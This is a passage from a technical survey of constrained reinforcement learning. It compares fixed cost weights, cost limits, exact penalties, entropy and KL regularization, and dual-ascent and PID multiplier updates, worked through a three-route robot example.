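They contrast these seven runs with constrained methods, which can reach the target in one run. The comparison is fair if the designer needs to land close to the limit, but there was little reason to here. Three of the earlier runs already had fewer than 50% of connections active, and training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven, so overshooting the requirement barely affected accuracy.

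In their other experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier that had to assign one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts its multiplier during training. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. The adaptive method's multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights they tried, 1 and 2.15.

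They also make an argument about accountability, which would hold even if tuning took no effort. Raising a limit from zero unsafe responses to five visibly changes what a system has to do. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect, but to a reviewer it looks like routine tuning. The developers can still measure how many unsafe responses the model gives, but they have not stated a level to compare the result with. This is a good reason to publish a limit, but less of a reason to train with one. A developer who trains with a fixed weight, announces a limit in advance and reports the measured cost against it is just as accountable as one who trains with the limit.

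### What an average cannot express

The coin-tossing robot satisfies J_C ≤ 2 even though it drives through hazards for four steps on half of its runs. If the designer wanted every run to be reasonably safe, the cost limit is wrong, and a weight that reproduces it would not help.

Changing the reward for each step cannot fix this in general. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a concave function of the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no per-step reward on the same states and actions can reproduce the effect of such a function, because if two reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by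 rescaling and shifting.

They also settle when several objectives can be reduced to one reward. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and show that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if some weighted sum of those objectives produces the same ranking. One of the rankings they consider corresponds to a cost limit. Policies within the limit rank by return, policies that exceed it rank by cost, and any policy within the limit ranks above any that exceeds it. No single reward reproduces this ranking except in three special cases:

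- return and cost rank all policies identically, with higher return always meaning lower cost
- no policy has a cost below the limit
- every policy is within the limit

On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, policies that are equally good under a weighted sum lie on parallel lines whose slope is the cost weight λ. Under a cost limit, equally good policies lie on a horizontal line if they are within the limit, where only return matters, and on a vertical line if they exceed it, where only cost matters. A fixed λ gives all the lines the same slope, so it cannot match both cases.

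The result depends on this demanding definition of a task. Skalse and Abate note that if the task is only to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, some reward function can always do so. For example, a designer could reward the robot for following the middle route, but would have to know in advance that this was the desired route. They also argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy.

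Some safety requirements allow no trade-off between cost and return. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a condition called Safety First, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if a good result is better than a mediocre one and the mediocre one is better than a disaster, some gamble between the good result and the disaster is exactly as good as the mediocre result. Under Safety First no such gamble exists, because a gamble with any chance of disaster is worse than the mediocre result and one with no chance of disaster is better.

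They prove that such preferences need two numbers, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the ordinary return. The agent compares these lexicographically, which means it prefers the higher probability and uses the return only to break ties. In one of their illustrations, an agent gives up a large reward to take a safer path, but takes the more rewarding of two equally risky paths.

In a fixed and finite environment, a large enough weight can have the same effect as a cost limit. Any λ above 1 sends the three-route robot the long way round. But the same weight can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a new route returns 8 and causes one unsafe step per hundred runs. It scores 8 − 0.01λ, which beats the long route's 6 unless λ is at least 200. At one unsafe step per thousand runs, the required weight rises to 2,000. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward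 may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

Strict priority has an advantage over a cost limit. When reward and cost are suitably discounted, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Under a cost limit there may be no such policy, as Szepesvári's two-state example shows. But an agent with strict priorities would give up any amount of return for the slightest reduction in risk. A delivery robot that runs a small risk of collision whenever it moves would never leave its depot. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic (strict-priority) objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

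### When a fixed weight is reasonable

Ramirez and colleagues apply their criticism only to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a weight may describe the problem better than a limit for a soft preference, or for a rough proxy with no meaningful threshold. For instance, a designer who mildly prefers smooth driving has no particular level of jerkiness in mind, so a hard limit would impose an arbitrary threshold.

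They also concede that a fixed weight is simple to use and often gives acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the adaptive method solved their cosine problem only after they damped its updates. Neither method ensures that a system that meets a limit on training data will also meet it in use. If the loss and the cost are both convex functions of the parameters, using the correct multiplier as the weight makes the constrained solution a minimizer of the weighted sum, and the only minimizer if the loss is strictly convex.

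### Penalizing only the excess

Ramirez and colleagues exempt one kind of fixed penalty from their criticism, the kind that applies only to cost above the limit:

J_R − κ max(0, J_C − d)

When d = 2, a robot with a cost of 1 or 2 receives no penalty, while a robot with a cost of 3 receives a penalty of κ. With κ = 2, the randomizing robot's score rises from 6 to 8 as its probability of taking the short route increases from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 6 as the probability increases to 1. The coin toss is now the only best policy.

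A penalty is exact if maximizing the penalized score gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to each policy update and states that the penalty is exact when κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which applies the method to autonomous driving, gives the same condition for constrained problems in general and notes that one value of κ can serve several constraints. Strictly, κ has to be larger than the multiplier. In the route problem the multiplier is 1, and at κ = 1 every policy that takes the short route at least half the time gets the same score of 8.

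When the problem is not convex, κ may have to be larger still. If the robot cannot choose its route by tossing a coin, the short route scores 10 − 2κ and the middle route scores 7.5, so the middle route wins once κ exceeds 1.25. A penalty on the excess can therefore select a route that no weight on total cost can. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.6, the point x = π/2 has a loss of 0 and exceeds the limit by 0.4. The constrained solution has a loss of 0.8, so it becomes the best choice only once κ exceeds 2, even though the multiplier there is 0.75.

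The sharp corner at the limit is essential. If the penalty is κ times the square of the excess, its slope at the limit is zero, so going slightly over adds almost no penalty. The randomizing robot then does best with a cost of 2 + 1/(2κ), which is 2.1 at κ = 5 and stays above 2 for every finite κ. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) avoids this by combining a squared penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. The squared term speeds up the return to safety, and because it is zero within the limit, it does not change the solutions of the problem's standard optimality conditions.

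A penalty on the excess depends on the average cost over all runs, so a designer cannot build it into the reward for each step, and the training algorithm has to estimate J_C separately. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from data collected with the previous policy, and show that the resulting error can grow in proportion to κ. The multiplier that separates a κ small enough to allow violations from one large enough to make the updates unreliable is usually unknown. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) sets κ to 5 and reports that this value worked across its tasks.

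A fixed penalty for each unsafe event can be enough when the robot must never enter a hazard and starts from a state where it can avoid hazards indefinitely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds that in this case every sufficiently large penalty works in theory, but it recommends the smallest one that suffices because a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical difficulties. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the analysis to objectives with an entropy bonus, where a large enough penalty can make the risk as small as the designer likes but does not eliminate it.

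## How the entropy coefficient changes which trajectories are preferred

When α is zero and the cost weight λ is fixed, the robot's best policy is to take the highest-scoring route on every run, unless two routes tie. If α is above zero, the best policy takes every available route with some probability. These probabilities depend on α, the routes' scores R − λC, and the number of different trajectories each route contains, which has no effect without entropy.

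### The soft Bellman equation

Take a state s with a finite number of actions, and suppose the soft value of every possible next state s′ is already known. As before, the value of action a is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

and the robot has to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximize

Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + αH(π(·|s))

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve a slightly more general version of this problem by rewriting it. Define the distribution

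π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The quantity to maximize then equals

α log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α) − α KL(π‖π*)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π*) = Σₐ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π*(a|s)) measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The other term does not depend on π, so the best choice is π* itself. This is the softmax policy, and the value it achieves is

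V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

This equation and the formula for Q together form the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q(s,a) instead of the logarithm. With n actions, the soft value lies between that maximum and the maximum plus α log n.

The softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability and makes one action exp(gap/α) times as likely as another, where the gap is the difference between their values. A gap of 1 makes the better action 2.7 times as likely at α = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1.

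If the problem has a fixed number of steps, a program can compute the values backwards from the last step. Otherwise it can use soft policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's soft values and moving the policy towards their softmax. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that this method converges to the best policy in the class the program searches.

### From actions to trajectories

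Suppose that each action has a certain outcome, that the run has a fixed maximum length and that there is no discounting. The softmax policy can then be written as

π(a|s) = exp((r − λc + V(s′) − V(s))/α)

The probability of a trajectory is the product of these terms along it. Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The value at the end of the run is zero, which leaves

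P(trajectory) = exp((R − λC − V(s₀))/α)

V(s₀) is the same for every trajectory from the starting state, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp((R − λC)/α). *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) uses this result under the same three conditions.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the formula in a different way, which shows why random outcomes cause problems. We shift the rewards so that r − λc is never positive, and give each step an imaginary test that it passes with probability exp((r − λc)/α). The robot acts uniformly at random, and we keep only the runs that pass every test. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, a trajectory's share of these runs is proportional to exp((R − λC)/α).

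If outcomes are partly random, passing every test is also evidence of good luck. The surviving runs then overstate how well risky actions turn out, and the value of an action becomes

Q(s,a) = r − λc + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

Suppose that λ = 1 and α = 1, and that a shortcut returns 8 but has a 1% chance of 500 unsafe steps. Its average score is 3, yet this formula gives it a value of 7.99. A robot using the formula would take the shortcut about seven times as often as the long route, which scores 6. Levine calls such behaviour risk-seeking. He corrects it by holding the probabilities of outcomes fixed and letting only the policy vary, which restores the average E[V(s′)] and thus the soft Bellman equation above. The robot then takes the shortcut about a twentieth as often as the long route. Because it can weigh only the average result of each action, two trajectories that differ only by luck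 no longer have probabilities in proportion to exp((R − λC)/α).

The formula also fails under discounting. Levine points out that a discount factor γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, which makes even a deterministic environment random. The values then no longer cancel completely in the product of action probabilities.

### The three routes with entropy

Suppose that each of the three routes consists of a single trajectory, with the weaker middle route. At λ = 1 and α = 1 the probabilities are:

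| Route | Return | Cost | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.38 |

The expected cost is 2 and the expected return is 7.88. The robot now takes the middle route on almost a quarter of its runs, although it would not choose that route at any cost weight when α is zero. The expected return is 0.12 lower than with the coin toss between the short and long routes, which has the same expected cost. The soft value at the start is 6.96, made up of an average score of 5.88 and an entropy of 1.07.

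Many trajectories can also follow the same route. On the long way round, the robot might have 20 equally good ways to steer across an open floor, while the gap between the hazards leaves only one. If all trajectories in a class have the same return and cost, the probability of the class is proportional to n exp((R − λC)/α), where n is the number of trajectories in it. Leaving out the middle route, the short and long classes are equally likely when

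λ = 1 + (α/4) log(n_short/n_long)

| Short trajectories | Long trajectories | Equal at α = 1 | Equal at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | λ = 1 | λ = 1 |
| 1 | 20 | λ = 0.25 | λ = −0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | λ = 1.75 | λ = 2.50 |

The negative entry means that a robot with 20 long trajectories and α = 2 prefers the long route even when hazard cost has no weight (λ = 0), taking it on 73% of runs. With 20 trajectories through the hazards and only one around them, λ must reach 2.50 before the safe route is as likely as the unsafe one.

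Deleu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a program that builds molecules by adding fragments one at a time. If two orders of assembly lead to the same molecule, that molecule comes up twice as often as its score warrants. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) adds that the number of paths typically grows exponentially with their length, which strongly favours outcomes that take more steps to reach. In the route problem, each additional step on the long route that offers two equally good actions doubles the number of long trajectories and lowers the threshold by (α/4) log 2, or about 0.17 at α = 1. Twenty such steps lower it by about 3.5. A designer can therefore change which route the robot prefers by making it choose more often, without changing the rewards, the costs or either coefficient.

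Deleu and colleagues correct for this by adding a reward term that divides the weight of one trajectory among all the trajectories that lead to the same outcome. Dividing it equally among the 20 long trajectories lowers each one's score by α log 20, about 3.0 at α = 1, and returns the threshold to λ = 1. But the designer has to decide which trajectories lead to the same outcome, which is harder for driving than for molecules.

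The entropy bonus favours regions where the robot has many acceptable options. If a mistake near a hazard closes off options, the bonus makes the robot keep its distance. *Viability of Future Actions* finds that a higher temperature moves the policy's most likely path further from forbidden states. But the bonus draws the robot towards danger when the hazard zone is wide and the safe detour is a narrow corridor.

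### How expected cost responds to each coefficient

The trajectory formula gives exact rates of change. Write S for the score R − λC. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is S/α minus a normalizing term, and differentiating it gives

d log P/dλ = −(C − E[C])/α

d log P/dα = −(S − E[S])/α²

The expected cost is the sum of P·C over trajectories, so its derivative is the average of C times d log P. This gives

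dE[C]/dλ = −Var(C)/α

dE[C]/dα = −Cov(C, R − λC)/α²

The variance is never negative, so a higher weight never raises the expected cost, just as without entropy. The rate is also finite for any positive α, which is why entropy smooths the jumps. With one trajectory per route, raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01 has these effects:

| α | Expected cost at λ = 0.99 | Expected cost at λ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
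| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.97 |

In problems with random outcomes or discounting, the derivative with respect to λ has the same form, but the variance includes only variation from the robot's own choices. It is the sum along the run, with the usual discount, of each state's variance in expected future cost across actions. Variation in cost due to luck alone does not make the policy more sensitive to λ.

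*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) proves a bound for this wider class of problems. If every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, the expected cost cannot change faster than a constant divided by α. The constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99, so the bound rules out jumps but allows changes steep enough to look like jumps in practice.

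Smoothing also removes the ties that prevented a fixed weight from reproducing a cost limit. When α is positive, exactly one policy is best for each λ, and its expected cost falls continuously as λ rises. A designer who wants an expected cost of 1 in the route problem can set α = 0.1 and λ = 1.027. This policy mostly mixes the short and long routes and hardly ever takes the middle one. But the weight has to be precise, because an error of 0.01 in λ shifts the expected cost by about 0.3. Raising α makes the weight easier to set but moves the policy further from the one that maximizes return within the limit.

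The effect of α on hazard cost can go either way. If the dangerous trajectories have above-average scores, the covariance is positive and a higher temperature lowers the cost. If they have below-average scores, a higher temperature raises it. With one trajectory per route:

| α | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.84 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 2 | 1.31 |
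| 10 | 2.14 | 2 | 1.86 |

At λ = 0.5 the robot mostly drives through the hazards and randomness sometimes sends it round them, while at λ = 1.5 the reverse happens. Safety-minded designers usually choose weights that make the robot mostly go round, and with those weights more entropy tends to increase the hazard cost unless λ is raised as well. Without an entropy bonus, any λ above 1 brings the cost to zero. Keeping the expected cost at 0.1 requires a λ of about 2.3 at α = 1 and about 3.8 at α = 2.

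By the same method, expected return changes with λ at a rate of −Cov(R, C)/α. This rate is positive if trajectories with high hazard cost also tend to have low returns, as they would if the entropy bonus kept the robot wandering into hazards that aren't on any useful route. Raising λ would then improve both return and safety.

### Very low and very high temperatures

As α approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring trajectory, or is split equally among those that tie for first place. At λ = 1 with one trajectory per route, the limiting policy therefore takes the short and long routes with probability 1/2 each, which happens to be the best policy for a cost limit of 2. With 20 long trajectories and one short one, the limiting policy at λ = 1 takes the short route with probability 1/21.

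Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for finite problems. As α approaches zero, the policy converges to the one with the most entropy among those that are optimal without a bonus. To stop the number of later options from deciding ties, they propose computing the soft values at a much lower temperature than the one used to choose actions. As both temperatures and the ratio of the first to the second approach zero, the robot comes to pick evenly among the best actions in each state. If its first action commits it to the short or the long route, it then takes each on half its runs, however many trajectories follow. For problems with continuous states or actions, they know of no general guarantee that the ordinary low-temperature policies converge.

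At the other extreme, a very large α makes all trajectories equally likely. The expected cost is then the average cost of the trajectories that the layout allows. It is 0.27 with one short, one middle and 20 long trajectories, and 3.73 with 20 short, one middle and one long. The cost weight λ has no influence in this limit unless it grows along with α.

### Entropy in future states or only in the current one

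The soft Bellman equation counts the policy's entropy in future states towards the value of the current action, as soft actor-critic does. Many other programs count entropy differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which each update shifts probability towards actions that did better than the policy's average in the same state, and a clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) and *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describe adding an entropy bonus with its own coefficient to PPO's objective. In the usual implementation, the bonus covers the policy's action distribution in the states it visits, but the estimates of how well actions did come from the reward alone, so an action gets no extra credit for leading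 to a state with many good options.

Schulman and colleagues call the version without future entropy "naive" and the version with it "proper". They compare the loss of entropy to mental effort, where the naive version counts the effort of the current decision but ignores the later effort it causes. The naive version's updates therefore do not follow the gradient of J_R − λJ_C + αH. If training converges, the policy in each state is still a softmax, but of ordinary action values that leave out future entropy.

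The two versions can make the robot prefer different routes at the same coefficients. Suppose the robot first chooses between the short and the long route, and the long route then branches into 20 equally good trajectories. With λ = 0.6 and α = 1, the short route scores 7.6 and the long one 6. Under the current-state bonus, the robot takes the short route on 83% of runs, and the expected cost is 3.3. Counting future entropy adds log 20 to the long route's score, so the robot takes the short route on only 20% of runs, and the expected cost is 0.8. (If all 20 branches started at the junction as separate actions, the two versions would agree.) An α tuned for PPO therefore does not carry over to soft actor-critic, even with identical rewards and costs.

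Future entropy also changes how much the robot gains from keeping a run going. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and can end the run only by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1. At α = 0.2, acting uniformly at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 or so for every step it avoids finishing. Soft actor-critic with this fixed α made hardly any progress. A variant that removed entropy from the value estimates but kept it when updating the policy succeeded, as did one that subtracted the running average of the entropy bonus.

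A version of soft actor-critic that adjusts α during training eventually solved the chain too, but more slowly. When the task had no ending, all three methods found the best behaviour, which supports the explanation that the problem comes from entropy bonuses stopping when the run ends. The effect also appeared on a simulated two-legged walker, where one partly trained robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, which kept the run going without moving it forward.

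When an accident ends the run, positive entropy acts as a reward for surviving and gives the agent another reason to avoid hazards. Entropy can be negative for a continuous controller that needs precise actions, and Yu and colleagues note that the agent may then tend to end the run early. If crashing is the quickest way to do that, the bonus encourages crashes.

The evidence on which version works better is mixed. Schulman and colleagues compared them on Atari games with a coefficient of 0.01. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better, even though they had tuned the other settings for the naive one. Yu and colleagues found that leaving entropy out of the value estimates gave comparable or better results on a range of continuous control tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that entropy can mislead training, built a small example in which soft actor-critic, unlike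 PPO, favours a branch that always ends in a loss.

### Staying close to a reference policy

An entropy bonus draws the robot towards uniformly random behaviour. A designer may prefer to draw it towards a particular reference policy π_ref, such as an earlier controller that works reasonably well. The objective then replaces the entropy in each state with a penalty:

J_R − λJ_C − α E[Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π_ref(·|sₜ))]

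Schulman and colleagues' derivation covers this case with almost no change. The best policy is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

with V(s) = α log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α). When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp((R − λC)/α). Both sensitivity formulas hold unchanged. A very large α now leads back to the reference policy instead of to uniform randomness.

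In the route problem, the reference probabilities take over the role of the trajectory counts, and the short and long routes are equally likely at

λ = 1 + (α/4) log(p_ref(short)/p_ref(long))

If the old controller drove through the hazards on 95% of its runs and took the long route on the rest, this is about 1.74 at α = 1. The new policy keeps some of the old controller's tendency to drive through hazards, so the designer has to raise λ to offset it.

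For a uniform reference over n actions, the KL divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the KL penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by α log n per step. This constant doesn't matter if all runs have the same length. Schulman and colleagues found that it made a large difference on Atari games, where the length varies. With the entropy bonus, a method that learns soft action values did slightly better than its standard counterpart, but with the KL penalty it did worse. They suggest that the advantage may have come from the constant, which rewards longer games, and not from the entropy itself.

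In language model training, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, the state is a prompt, and a whole response is a single action. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the resulting formula with a safety score in place of a cost. They show that the curvature of the dual function, the best Lagrangian score at each λ, equals the average variance of the safety score across responses to the same prompt, divided by α. This is the formula for dE[C]/dλ in another form, because the slope of the dual function is the expected safety score minus its required level. They can also estimate the dual function from the reference model's responses to find the weight that meets a safety requirement before training the new model. In one illustration, they used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

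The reference policy also limits the new one, which can never take an action that π_ref never takes, whatever the values of λ and α. Jhaveri and colleagues give an extreme example in which the action is a number between 0 and 1, only exactly 0.5 earns a reward of 1, and the reference is uniform. The reference picks exactly 0.5 with probability zero, so the penalized policy earns nothing, even as α approaches 0. Similarly, if the robot's reference policy were an old controller that always drove through the hazards, no cost weight could make the new policy take the long route.

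## Methods that adjust the weights during training

A designer who has a cost limit d but no cost weight can let the training algorithm search for λ. The simplest method, dual ascent, alternates between training the policy and correcting the weight:

1. Train the policy for a while on J_R − λJ_C.
2. Run the policy and measure its expected cost J_C.
3. Add K_I(J_C − d) to λ, where K_I is a small positive step size.
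4. If λ is now negative, set it to zero. Then return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d))

The weight λ rises when the hazard cost J_C exceeds the limit d and falls when J_C is below it. It stays non-negative because a negative weight would reward the robot for entering hazards. The dual function gives the best Lagrangian score at each λ, and its slope is d − J_C. The update therefore moves λ down this slope towards the optimal multiplier, which is why some papers call the method dual descent. This multiplier is useful because the duality gap is zero, so the dual function's minimum equals the best objective value achievable within the cost limit.

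### A short run

Suppose the three-route robot has a cost limit of 2 and mixes only the short route (return 10, cost 4) and the long route (return 6, cost 0). A mixture with expected cost C has an expected return of 6 + C, so its weighted score is 6 + (1 − λ)C. Each round of training changes C by 1 − λ, the slope of that score, but keeps C between 0 and 4. The robot starts at C = 1 with λ = 0, and K_I is 0.25.

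| Round | Cost after training | J_C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 3.81 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| 7 | 2.24 | 0.24 | 1.99 |
| 8 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 0.44 | −1.56 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −1.97 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.10 | −1.90 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.66 | −1.34 | 0.11 |
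| 13 | 1.55 | −0.45 | 0.00 |

The right weight is 1, and λ passes it in round 4. But the cost is then at its maximum, so λ keeps rising. By the time the cost is back near the limit, λ is almost 2, and the robot becomes far more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls to zero and the cycle starts again. The cost swings even if λ starts at the right weight. With λ = 1 and C = 1 at the start, the slack in the first round lowers λ, and the cost goes on to swing between about 1 and 3.

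Stooke and colleagues explain the overshoot in terms of control engineering. Dual ascent is integral control, meaning λ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses. This sum is largest just as the excess ends, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. In the table, the cost peaks in round 4 and λ in round 7 of a cycle of about 12 rounds. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200.

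### Proportional and derivative terms

Their remedy is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, a standard technique for thermostats and motors. After each round the algorithm computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂)

The integral term K_I I is dual ascent. The proportional term K_PΔ responds to the current excess cost and disappears when the excess does, so λ starts to fall while the cost is still coming down. The derivative term K_D∂ responds to a rising cost, even when the cost is within the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't impede improvements in safety.

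In the robot example, adding K_P = 0.5 lowers the peak cost from 4 to 3.25 and keeps the cost within 0.13 of the limit from round 7 on. Adding K_D = 0.5 as well lowers the peak to 2.91, because λ rises to 0.5 in round 1, when the cost has just reached the limit.

If the rounds are short enough to treat as continuous time, the cost under the first two terms obeys

C″ + K_P C′ + K_I(C − d) = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The integral term acts as the spring, pulling the cost towards the limit, and the proportional term acts as friction. Without friction, the mass never comes to rest. Stooke and colleagues derive the general version from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which some friction can also come from the curvature of the return and cost functions. The example has no friction from curvature because both functions are linear in C.

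The integral term is still necessary. When the cost is steady at the limit, the other two terms are zero, but λ must stay at 1 to keep the robot there. The integral I must therefore reach 4, so the robot has to accumulate a net excess of 4 units first, whatever the values of K_P and K_D. In general, if λ starts at zero, the net excess needed is the optimal multiplier divided by K_I.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on the Safety Gym tasks. On the goal task with the four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, they varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude. With dual ascent, a larger K_I made the cost oscillations faster and smaller until they vanished, but it also reduced the return. On a related task, they traced the lower return to the multiplier λ jumping between extremes from one update to the next, which left few updates for learning the task. Adding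 a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for any K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. In its small random problems, a larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. This is probably because the paper uses one learning rate for both the policy and λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues changed only the rate for λ. In the robot example, raising K_I alone from 0.25 to 1 halves the swing, so that the cost cycles between 1 and 3. If the policy's step grows in the same proportion, the cycle speeds up but does not shrink, as long as both steps remain small.

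PID control refines dual ascent. Tessler and colleagues' *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) was an early deep learning version of dual ascent. It trained a single critic, a network that predicts future payoffs, on reward and weighted cost combined. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost, because a combined critic is out of date whenever λ changes quickly. They also point out that the convergence proof for the 2018 method requires λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the policy may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

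### Why entropy helps convergence

Training the policy fully between updates of λ can make the oscillation worse. Suppose the robot finds the best policy for the current weight in every round, with K_I = 0.3. Starting from λ = 0, it takes the short route twice, which raises λ to 1.2, and then the long route, which lowers λ to 0.6. From then on it alternates between the short route, with a cost of 4, and the long route, with a cost of 0.

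With a limit of 2, the dual function is V-shaped, with a slope of −2 to the left of λ = 1 and +2 to the right. Because the slope does not shrink near the bottom, λ never settles with a fixed step size. At λ = 1 there is no single slope, because every mixture of the two routes is equally good there.

An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient α removes the kink because the softmax formula gives exactly one best policy at each λ. The slope of the dual function is then d minus that policy's cost. With all three routes available, α = 1 and the same K_I, the costs in the first four rounds are 3.78, 3.21, 2.31 and 2.03.

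Even with the entropy bonus, dual ascent can still fail to settle if its step size, K_I, is too large. The slope of the dual function changes at a rate of Var(C)/α, where Var(C) is the variance of the cost across the robot's runs. Near the right weight, this rate is about 3 at α = 1, so dual ascent settles if K_I is below about 0.65. At α = 0.1 the rate is about 40, so K_I has to be below 0.05.

Entropy also helps when training is incomplete. In the 13-round example, it adds curvature to the score, which acts as friction in the spring equation, much like a proportional term with K_P = α/4. Once the cost is near the limit, the swing shrinks by about 13% per round at α = 1, but only about 1% at α = 0.1.

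Ying and colleagues also prove that, with entropy regularization, if the dual function at some λ is within ε of its minimum, the best policy for that λ misses the best return and the cost limit by at most a constant multiple of √ε. This guarantee doesn't hold without entropy, because a policy that is best for the λ that exactly minimizes the dual function can still break the cost limit.

### Averages and last policies

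Older guarantees for alternating methods mostly apply to an average over training. In the 13-round run, the cost averaged 2.00 over rounds 2 to 13, exactly the limit, but it exceeded the limit in six of those twelve rounds, by 1.3 on average. Müller and colleagues use the term "error cancellation" for low-cost rounds offsetting high-cost ones in this way. They compare it to driving a vehicle into a wall and making up for it by driving too carefully the next time.

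In theory, a designer could deploy the average by saving every policy and drawing one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may break the limit badly. Theorists have therefore recently studied how quickly the last policy, the one a designer would deploy, approaches the solution.

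Ying and colleagues solve the entropy-regularized problem for each λ in an inner loop and update λ in an outer loop. After T policy updates, the error in return and cost for this regularized problem is roughly proportional to 1/T. Getting within ε of the solution to the original, unregularized problem requires a small α and about 1/ε² updates.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops the inner loop and updates the policy and λ once each per round with the same step size, because methods that run at two speeds are hard to tune. To make this converge, it adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on λ² that shrinks λ slightly at every update. The method needs about 1/ε⁶ rounds. Müller and colleagues extend it to any number of cost limits in problems with a fixed number of steps, where it needs about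 1/ε¹⁰ rounds.

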